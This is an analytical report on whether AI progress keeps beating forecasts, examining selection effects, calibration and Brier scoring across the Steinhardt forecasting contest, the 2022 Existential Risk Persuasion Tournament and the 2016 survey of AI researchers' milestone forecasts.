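# Selection effects in claims that AI progress keeps beating forecasts

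## The claim, and how selection could produce it

AI forecasting means recording predictions, each with a date or a probability, about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do. Forecasters include AI researchers answering surveys, company executives, members of the public on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They usually forecast milestones, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), a medal in a competition, or the ability to do a chore like folding laundry as well as a person can. The bigger question is when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which roughly means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do.

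Many people who review past AI forecasts report that milestones keep arriving sooner than forecasters predicted. This early-arrival claim matters because people use it to argue that forecasters' dates for AGI are probably too late as well, and that anyone who relies on those dates should move them earlier.

Nobody looks back over a complete record of forecasts, because people chose which questions to ask and which answers to discuss afterwards. A selection effect is the distortion that arises when the cases we see depend on how they turned out. In principle, such an effect could produce the whole pattern of AI progress beating forecasts.

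### Who makes the claim and who doubts it

Benjamin Todd (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the claim in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers did so somewhat less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and not by much, since what they expected in six months took six to 18. Todd's most extreme example is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

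Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, had made a similar case in 2023 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, in a post drafted with Kelsey Piper. Part of the evidence was MATH, a benchmark of school contest problems on which models had far exceeded the forecasts. Cotra predicted that many experts would soon be surprised again, based on past misses and on the view that forecasters were badly underestimating how much companies would spend on training. Cotra then made forecasts in mid-January 2026 for the end of that year, and by early March judged them already much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, written as a textbook chapter, treat it as settled that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, and give this as a reason why safety measures lag.

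The doubters have different objections. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded a list of milestones that AI researchers had dated in 2016 and found six forecasts too early and six too late, "no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism". He also reports that a repeat of the survey in 2022 did err in one direction, so he does not deny that forecasters sometimes underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people and concludes that they were mostly right about benchmark scores, but underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about AI.

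In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) objects to how progress is measured. Much of the recent surprise concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Naam calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is right, a model can reach a benchmark milestone early without having the ability people took the milestone to represent.

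### Three questions under one heading

People disagree partly because they conflate three questions: whether the forecasts were wrong, whether they were wrong in one direction on average, and whether an error about next year's test scores carries over to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Nearly every forecast errs somewhat, so we learn little from a yes to the opening question. The argument about AGI dates depends on forecast bias, a tendency to err in one direction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions on AI and other subjects, 38 of which now have known answers. They underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of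 $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. So these forecasters didn't underestimate technological progress in general. Either they had a blind spot about AI, or the AI questions were unusual in some way.

Some AI forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. One example is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment by the scenario's writers, put actual progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Later data raised that estimate to about 75%.

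The hardest question is whether accuracy on short-run forecasts carries over to forecasts of AGI, and there is little evidence on it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks. This is only indirect evidence, because the finding concerns catastrophe rather than AGI dates, and the short-run questions covered bioweapons and energy as well as AI. Epoch AI's survey provides more direct evidence. People who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as people who expected it later. One explanation is that some people may expect fast benchmark gains but a distant AGI because they think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. 80,000 Hours' review *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls AI researchers' past estimates too pessimistic, but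 it also warns that skill at forecasting near-term current events might not extend to radically novel events decades away.

Some errors do affect the predicted date, though, because it is calculated from the mistaken figures. Bio Anchors, Cotra's model of when AGI would arrive, depends on the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model underestimated that growth, and revised calculations moved its median date from 2053 to 2043. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. They call the acceleration due to AI very unexpected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes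 many others rethinking their dates after the same METR report, and many skeptics. Updates of this kind rest on a measured rate, so a skewed tally of milestones would not make them wrong, though other errors could.

A long run of forecast revisions in one direction is also a sign of bias, because a forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it now. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find such a run: surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In one pair of surveys a year apart, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. They think the agreement between methods strengthens the signal. It does, but perhaps less than it seems to, because everyone reads the same news and one large surprise can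 move every method at once. They also point out that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes, which are needed to check anyone's accuracy.

### How to judge a forecast

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose someone gives the end of 2030 as the median for each of ten milestones. If the forecasts are unbiased, about five of the milestones should have been reached by then. But if a critic checks in 2028 and counts only the milestones already reached, all of them will be early, however good the forecaster was. This problem affects date questions, which ask when something will happen and resolve only once it has. A fixed-date question, such as whether any model will score above 80% on a given test by December 31, 2027, resolves whether or not the score is reached.

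Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 50 milestones, about five should happen. If 15 do, the probabilities were too low. One such milestone being reached shows very little, since events with a 10% chance happen often. Fifteen milestones reached are weaker evidence if a single new model achieved them all in the same month.

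The Brier score turns accuracy into one number. For each event, take the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average over all *N* events:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

If a forecaster gave 80% to something that happened and 30% to something that didn't, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, and the Brier score is their average, 0.065. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring removes the direction of the error. Giving 20% to a milestone that arrives produces a squared error of 0.64, the same as giving 80% to one that doesn't. A bad Brier score therefore shows that forecasts were wrong, but not whether they predicted progress that was too slow or too fast.

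### Four ways to select for surprise

Benchmark makers want their tests to stay useful for a while, so they favor questions that current models get wrong. This selection makes the opening score low, so almost any later change is an increase. Some of the failures are also bad luck on particular questions, which the next model may get right without being any more capable. A forecaster who knows how the questions were chosen can allow for this, but people who read the low score as a measure of how far away the ability is will be misled.

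Memory also has a selection effect, because few people retell the story of a predicted leap that didn't happen. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year. If that progress had happened, models might by then have been completing eight-hour programming tasks half the time. They weren't, and progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. The general mood also contributes. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin recalls that people were gloomy about AI agents in October 2025 and had completely changed their minds two months later. He thinks such swings are partly independent of the technology.

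Publicity is another source of selection. A laboratory whose model solves a famous problem announces it, but has little reason to announce the problems on which the model made no progress. Outsiders therefore see the successes without the number of attempts. Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the mathematician Terence Tao includes a chapter on this selection bias in reported AI discoveries.

The last possible source of selection is that forecasts disproportionately cover verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly and easily, often with a program. Forecasters like these tasks because a question needs a clear answer. The same property makes them easy for developers to train models on, because a model can make many attempts while a program marks them, and training then reinforces whatever worked. Wiblin reports that the density of this feedback seems to be the best single predictor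 of where AI advances fastest. Forecasters may have underestimated progress on such tasks, but we can infer little from that about how soon an AI could run a shop, which involves dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Using hard tests and checkable tasks skews the set of questions before anyone knows the answers. Once the answers are known, people remember and publicize some forecasts more than others, which can make forecasters look biased even if they weren't. Counting the outcome of every forecast corrects this second effect, but not the skew in the questions.

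### How much can retelling do?

Suppose 100 milestones are forecast without bias, and 50 come early and 50 come late. If people retell 60% of the early arrivals and 15% of the late ones, there will be 30 early stories and, on average, 7.5 late ones. Early arrivals then make up 80% of the stories in circulation. A listener would conclude that AI beats the forecasts four times out of five, even though the forecasts were unbiased.

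The 60% and 15% are invented, and only their ratio matters. Retelling 4% of the early arrivals and 1% of the late ones gives the same 80%. More generally, if a share *e* of milestones really comes early, and people are *r* times as likely to retell an early arrival as a late one, then

share of stories about early arrival = *re* / (*re* + 1 − *e*)

With *e* at 0.5 and *r* at 4, this is 80%. It is also 80% with *e* at 0.8 and *r* at 1, which would mean that forecasters really did underestimate progress and people retold all outcomes equally often. A reader therefore cannot tell from the stories alone which case is true.

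The formula also limits how much selection can explain. Suppose 95% of the stories were about early arrivals, and early arrivals were still four times as likely to be retold as late ones. The true share of early arrivals would then be about 83%, which is a large bias even after the correction. If early and late arrivals were equally common, people would have to be 19 times as likely to retell an early one for retelling alone to produce the 95%. A skeptic who attributes the whole pattern to selection should give some reason to think the ratio is that high.

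The seven cases that follow range from forecasting contests and surveys of researchers to mathematics problems and a trial with working programmers. This report includes them because they are well documented and much debated, and because their questions came about in different ways. Some are evidence against the claim that AI progress keeps beating forecasts. They are not a random sample, since well-known cases have already passed through some of the filters just described, so the number in which AI came early can't be used to estimate how often it does in general.

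## Forecasts of MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad, 2021 to 2025

Much of the early evidence that AI progress beats forecasts comes from two forecasting contests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started one in August 2021. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the other, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In both, people wrote down probabilities before anyone knew the results, so we don't have to rely on their memories. Both groups badly underestimated progress on some AI benchmarks. But later accounts tend to leave out the benchmarks on which progress was ordinary or slow, and one famous miss, on the Mathematical Olympiad, could only have been recorded by 2025 if AI succeeded earlier than forecast.

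### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's research group offered prize money on Hypermind, a website where people earn money for accurate probability forecasts. Contestants answered fixed-date questions about the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes MATH and MMLU as the most notable of the four benchmarks. MATH consists of contest problems for which a model must produce its own answer, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a model can recognize what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures, to test adversarial robustness, which is how well a model classifies pictures after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

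A year later the scores were as follows.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 30, 2022 | Result | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Progress was faster than forecast on three benchmarks and slower on one. The results on video and robustness were close to the forecasts and within the forecasters' 90% prediction intervals, while the results on MATH and MMLU fell outside them. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. A model came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early.

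Few people at the time thought the crowd was too cautious. Steinhardt's group had released MATH earlier in 2021, and its creators had noted that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, so real progress would probably need better algorithms. At least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt was surprised that forecasters expected more than 50% accuracy by 2025, and took their forecast as a reason to expect faster progress.

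The forecasters may not have been very good, or may not have been trying. The prizes came to about $80 per person for each benchmark, spread over four years. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. One contestant thought that with a wider range the MMLU result might have fallen inside the 90% interval, but that the MATH result would almost certainly have stayed far out in the tail. Misses were also common among the contestants. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* reports finishing 70th of 146, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions.

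A separate forecast makes it harder to attribute the miss on MATH to the website or the pay. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Its members used a tool that let them enter any distribution. They gave about a 75% chance that the score in 2026 would be below 50.3%, the level a model reached in 2022. The website therefore explains little of the miss on MATH, though it may explain part of the miss on MMLU.

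The timing of the MATH result, however, was partly luck. A single model, Google's Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and Google published the result on June 30, the day the forecasts resolved. If it had published a day later, the record at resolution would have been about 7%, below the forecast of 12.7%, and the contest would have shown two benchmarks ahead of forecast and two behind. The forecast for the following June was only 21%, so the delay would have moved the miss to the second year, but it would also have made the first year's results less striking.

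### What forecasters learned in a year

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts of the next year's scores on MATH and MMLU. The results on June 30, 2023 were 69.6% and 86.4%. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, meaning Steinhardt had given a 41% chance of a lower score and so had slightly overestimated progress. The MMLU score was at the 66th percentile, a slight underestimate. The crowd on Metaculus made similar forecasts and did a little better.

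Hypermind's forecasters didn't do as well, even though they could revise their answers for a month after Steinhardt's forecasts were public. The MATH result was within their range this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. In July, their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt said then that this looked too low, because combining two already published methods would give about 74.2%. GPT-4 scored well above both figures.

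Steinhardt had made the MATH forecast by listing ways models might improve and estimating how many points each could add. Better methods of choosing among many attempted answers might add eight points, or as many as 25. More training on mathematics might add about five, and better prompting three to five. Steinhardt found it easy to imagine 14 points in all, and later put the actual gain at 18. The list omitted that larger models usually also train on more data, and Steinhardt hadn't considered that a new model might be worse than its predecessor in some respect. Still, most of the expected improvements happened, which suggests that the progress was predictable to someone who looked at the mechanisms.

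The verdict that Steinhardt overestimated MATH depends on the forecasting contest's rules. The paper behind the 69.6% also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but its developers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, Steinhardt's forecast would probably have been too low as well. Soon after the deadline, other researchers reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Readers of *AI forecasting two years in* argued about whether such a score should count, since many of the math contests that the problems come from forbid calculators.

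One reason outsiders tend to guess low may be that laboratories announce results months after getting them. A participant in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament commented that they had declined to forecast MMLU because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Everyone else was extrapolating from published scores, which were already out of date. This delay would bias forecasts towards slow progress even with a perfect sample of questions. It matters most for forecasts a year or so ahead, because several months is a large part of that period.

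The second year also changed Steinhardt's view of experts. After the first year, Steinhardt guessed that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd. Steinhardt based this on informal conversations and on having personally expected slower progress than the crowd did, but nobody had recorded the researchers' forecasts. When some AI experts registered forecasts in the 2022 tournament, Steinhardt judged them better than the generalists' forecasts. This may be partly a selection effect, because experts who bother to register forecasts are more likely to be right, but Steinhardt also thinks people answer more carefully when they have to give a number and might win money.

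### How four benchmarks became two

Early accounts of the contest included the bad news about robustness. A wiki page titled *Jacob Steinhardt* lists the blog Astral Codex Ten's links to Steinhardt's work, and two of the entries on the first year's results mention that AI was advancing faster than forecast while safety was advancing more slowly. For readers worried about AI, this was in some ways a more compelling story than fast progress alone.

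Later accounts covered fewer of the benchmarks. The abstract of Steinhardt's 2022 talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, names only MATH, though the talk was at a workshop on mathematical reasoning, where the audience would have had little interest in videos. *AI forecasting two years in* mentions that there were four benchmarks but grades the forecasts for only MATH and MMLU. By 2025, Grey and Segerie described a contest "to predict progress on two challenging benchmarks" and did not mention the other two.

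Each of these choices is reasonable and none requires misreporting a number, but together they about double the average miss. With all four benchmarks, progress beat the forecast three times out of four, by an average of 11.6 percentage points. With only two, it beat the forecast both times, by an average of 24 points. These averages are only a rough guide, because a point on MATH isn't equivalent to a point on a video test.

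A taste for surprises may not explain all of this. MATH and MMLU test language models, which soon became the center of the field, so people might have lost interest in the other two whatever the scores had been. Either way, the effect on later readers is the same, because tests on which models improve quickly are likely to attract more attention than other tests.

Grey and Segerie write that forecasters "again underestimated progress" in 2023, the second year, based partly on a MATH score at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. But that score was just below the forecast's median, so the forecast was slightly too high. Grey and Segerie also write that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. Steinhardt had that impression after the first year but concluded the opposite after the second. Hypermind's forecasters did underestimate MMLU again, so their summary has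 some basis, but it presents a mixed year, in which some forecasters had largely corrected their mistake, as a repeat of the first.

Psychologists have found that memory can also make events seem less surprising. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, many students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. On its own, this hindsight bias would weaken the claim that AI results arrive earlier than forecast, because people who thought in 2021 that 50% on MATH was absurd would later remember half expecting it.

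Written forecasts protect against hindsight bias because people can check the published number, but they don't control which forecasts people go back to. People are more likely to mention a forecast of 12.7% when the result was 50.3% than a forecast of 70.4% when the result was 66.6%. A surprising result with a written forecast is therefore likely to be retold for longer than either a private surprise, which people forget in hindsight, or a written forecast that was roughly right.

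By 2022, other forecasters knew about the MATH result, and one participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took it as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The tournament is therefore a harder test of the claim that AI progress arrives earlier than forecast, since at least some participants knew about the earlier miss and were trying not to repeat it.

### The 2022 tournament

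The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in various fields (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The sample of AI specialists was small, and only five to nine of them answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive. The "domain experts" figures on the AI benchmarks may also depend on a handful of people, and one or two more optimists could have changed them noticeably.

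Three of the resolved AI questions were about benchmark scores. Two again used MATH and MMLU, and the third used QuALITY, which tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages of text. Another question was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

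| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average over all four is 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts.

The institute chose the outcome after seeing the result, so the 21% that forecasters gave it is not in itself evidence of a bad forecast. Presumably each benchmark figure is the probability of a score at least as high as the one that models reached. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions, with an average of about 50%. On the three benchmarks the superforecasters averaged 12.2% and the experts 30%. Both averages are below 50%, so both groups expected less progress than there was.

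We can work out how often a group with no bias would do this badly by chance. Write the three figures as fractions and add them up to get a total *s*. If the questions are independent and *s* is no more than 1, the chance of a total that low is

*s*³ / 6

If the three questions were independent, unbiased superforecasters would have a 0.8% chance of missing this badly (*s* = 0.366), and unbiased experts would have a 12% chance (*s* = 0.899). But the questions aren't independent, because one better language model can raise all three scores at once. If the scores moved in perfect lockstep, the chances would be about 12% and 30%. The true chances are somewhere between these extremes, which leaves decent evidence of bias among the superforecasters and weak evidence among the experts.

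The superforecasters' forecasts were too low partly because they had not followed the news. In the tournament's opening stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, though Minerva had already reached 50.3%. Steinhardt says this was because they hadn't predicted Minerva. He adds that some may have run out of time, while experts may have had the advantage of knowing about the result. The superforecasters raised their forecasts by the final stage in October, but not by enough.

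Even forecasters who knew the field well underestimated progress when they looked further ahead. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and Steinhardt independently chose 80.7%. The experts gave only a 21.4% chance to the score that models reached, so that score must have been above their median, and it was probably above Steinhardt's forecast too. His forecast for 2023, made at around the same time, was about right. One benchmark is weak evidence, but the result fits a pattern in which well-informed forecasters are accurate about the next year and underestimate progress in the year after.

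The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen, and much more so about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These machines captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood language models better, but they may also have done better because people who work on a technology usually expect a lot from it, and in AI they happened to be right. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

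In the institute's comparison, individual forecasters in both groups failed to outperform either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The medians of many people's forecasts were much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that they beat the no-change algorithm, but they didn't beat the trend algorithm. The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters who expected something notable to happen did worse than the algorithms.

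This comparison covers all the resolved questions, including those about weapons and energy, so it does not show that people should have extended the trend on AI benchmarks. A new benchmark often has hardly any trend to extend. Anyone who drew a line through the MATH scores available in early 2021 would have predicted slow progress, as MATH's creators did. The history of *other* benchmarks after their release might have been a better guide. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, which is almost exactly what later happened on MATH. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of their release. That was easier to know in 2026 than in 2021, but a forecaster who had looked at a few such cases would at least have allowed for a sudden jump.

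### Why Olympiad gold had to look early

The most quoted number from the tournament is probably the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold. Unlike the benchmark figures, it comes from a question about dates. The institute had asked participants what year an AI would win a gold medal, so when AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, it could look up how much probability each group had put on a date that early.

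If no AI had reached gold by then, the question would have stayed open and been left out of the institute's review, which covers the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. It would have been left out even if gold had arrived after 2025 in the exact year forecasters thought most likely, or a decade after that year. So for people who expected the milestone well after 2025, the question could appear in the review only as an underestimate of AI progress, not as an accurate forecast or an overestimate.

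Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated milestones a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, with a median date of 2035, and these probabilities are exactly right. On average, two of the milestones will arrive by the end of 2025, and each will look about ten years early. The other 18 will not have happened, as the forecaster expected, but they will have no arrival dates to compare with the forecasts. Anyone who reviews only the milestones with known dates will therefore find two forecasts that look far too slow, even though the forecaster's probabilities were right.

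This doesn't take much bad luck. The chance that at least one of the 20 milestones arrives is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. So most perfectly calibrated forecasters with a list like this will have at least one miss that looks embarrassing, and no dated successes to set against it.

We can correct for this selection effect by scoring every milestone on whether it had arrived by a fixed date, here the end of 2025. We compare each outcome with the probability the forecaster gave that the milestone would arrive by then. Two of the 20 milestones arrived, as many as forecast. The Brier score is 0.09 over all 20 but 0.81 over the two that arrived, so scoring only those two makes the same forecaster look nine times as bad.

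Explaining a 2.3% event by selection requires more failed long shots that nobody mentions than explaining a 10% event does. A well-calibrated forecaster would need about 30 unrelated milestones, each with a 2.3% chance, to have an even chance of seeing at least one arrive. At the experts' 8.6%, eight would be enough. The tournament's 172 questions covered everything from pandemics to nuclear weapons, so it seems unlikely that they included 30 comparable AI milestones, but eight similar long shots across all subjects is plausible. The superforecasters' 2.3% therefore still looks too low, but I don't find the outcome surprising given the experts' 8.6% if we count the long shots that failed.

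The tournament contained at least one other AI date question, about when a single system would first meet four conditions. The system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than about 100 hours of play. Hadshar gives a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. The question was still open when the institute reviewed its results, so it added nothing to the count. If a system had met the conditions early, the question would have added another striking miss.

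Forecasts from a different group have the same selection problem. After Minerva's result in 2022, forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for Olympiad gold from about ten years away to about seven, but it took three. They were better informed than the tournament's superforecasters seem to have been and still expected gold too late, which is some reason to think the milestone really was surprising. But it is the same milestone, and people looked up the old Metaculus forecast for the same reason they looked up the tournament's.

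### What the fixed-date questions leave

The questions about MATH and MMLU avoid this problem because the tournament's participants forecast the scores for fixed dates, in 2024 and 2030. The QuALITY question was also about the size of a score and appears to have worked the same way. Steinhardt's questions also all had fixed dates.

Forecasters expected too much, however, on a fixed-date question about QuALITY. In Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), 36 people predicted the best score, which includes a penalty for wrong answers, on the benchmark's harder questions by January 1, 2025. Their median was 80.6, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 71.4 to 89.3. The result was 69.7. Metaculus accepted forecasts until the question closed in January 2025, so these people could learn from more than two years of progress after the tournament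 ended.

This doesn't contradict the tournament's result, since the questions, scoring and forecasters were all different. It may not even mean that models were worse at reading than people thought, because a benchmark record includes only the scores that someone has produced and reported, and developers have little reason to test their newest models on an old benchmark. Steinhardt noticed something similar with MMLU in 2023, when several known improvements would probably have raised the record but no one had formally tried them. Still, a forecaster has to predict the reported score, which here was lower than expected. People who collect examples of AI beating forecasts have no reason to look for a question like this.

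Even without Olympiad gold, the misses on MATH and MMLU are too large to dismiss as products of retelling. But the same two tests provided the large surprises in Steinhardt's contest and two of the three benchmark surprises in the tournament. Progress on both came largely from general improvements in language models, so a forecaster who underestimated those improvements in 2022 would have been wrong about both tests, and about QuALITY too. We have good evidence that many forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated language models, but much less evidence about how they would have done on a broad range of AI milestones. On the one robustness benchmark in the sample, progress was slower than forecast.

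More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five of the experts answered. This question has a fixed date, unlike the one about Olympiad gold.

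## The 32 tasks of the 2016 survey of AI researchers

The Olympiad question entered the record only after AI had succeeded, so it could only count against the forecasters. A fairer test is to fix a list of milestones before anyone knows the outcomes, and then check every item on the same day. A 2016 survey of AI researchers has such a list, with forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Two people graded all of them in 2023. AI had done about as many of the tasks as the researchers expected, but often different ones.

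### The list and the forecasts

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to the 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 answered in May and June 2016. The team developed the questions by interviewing machine learning researchers, so the list reflects what the field cared about at the time. Eight of the 32 tasks involve games, for example, but nobody could have picked any of the tasks based on how they turned out.

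Each respondent forecast four randomly chosen tasks. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Some tasks had as few as 24 forecasters across both forms of the question, so some medians rest on only about a dozen answers.

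AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median forecasts for all 32 tasks. The table shows ten of them, in years after the survey. The last column gives the verdict from Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023).

| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 | 3 | 5.5 | Yes |
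| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Beat the best humans at StarCraft 2 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 2 | 5.5 | 10 | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2 | 7 | 15 | No |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 5 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 3 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
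| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 5 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 15 | 35 | 55 | No |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 10 | 50 | 90 | No |

### The count in 2023

Levermore graded the list about six and a half years after the survey. A task counted as feasible if a laboratory could finish it within a year, so any task that was feasible five and a half years after the survey should have been done by then, at least if someone had tried it. Levermore therefore compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023 with the chances the researchers had given of each task becoming feasible within five and a half years.

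For a rough estimate, Levermore put four tasks at a 5% chance, 14 at 15%, six at 30%, five at 55%, two at 80% and one at 90%. The expected number of tasks is the sum of these probabilities:

4(0.05) + 14(0.15) + 6(0.30) + 5(0.55) + 2(0.80) + 1(0.90) = 9.35

Levermore rounded this to nine and judged that AI had done ten.

If the tasks are independent, luck alone would make the count vary around 9.35 with a standard deviation of 2.2, since a task with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance and the total is 4.9. Unbiased forecasts would usually give a count between 7 and 12, so a count of 10 or 11 is no sign of bias. The tasks aren't really independent, which makes the plausible range wider.

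A test this loose might miss a real bias. Drawing straight lines between each task's three dates gives an expected count of about 9 after five and a half years. If AI had progressed 1.5 times as fast as the researchers expected, the count should have been about 15, and if it had progressed two-thirds as fast, about 5. The actual count of 10 or 11 is decent evidence against an error that large in either direction, but it can't rule out a small one.

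The Brier scores are consistent with this. Levermore's revised grading gives the researchers a score of 0.21 (0.19 in the first version). They would have scored 0.26 if all their dates had been 1.5 times later and 0.29 if the dates had been 1.5 times sooner. This comparison is somewhat fragile because five of the 32 median dates were at 5 or 5.5 years, so close to the cutoff that a small shift moves them across it.

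A score of 0.21 is also not very impressive, because giving every task the same 29% chance (the expected count of 9.35 divided by 32) would have scored about 0.215. The researchers got the total right but had only a weak idea of which tasks would come first. They did have some idea, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, though that was a single shuffle.

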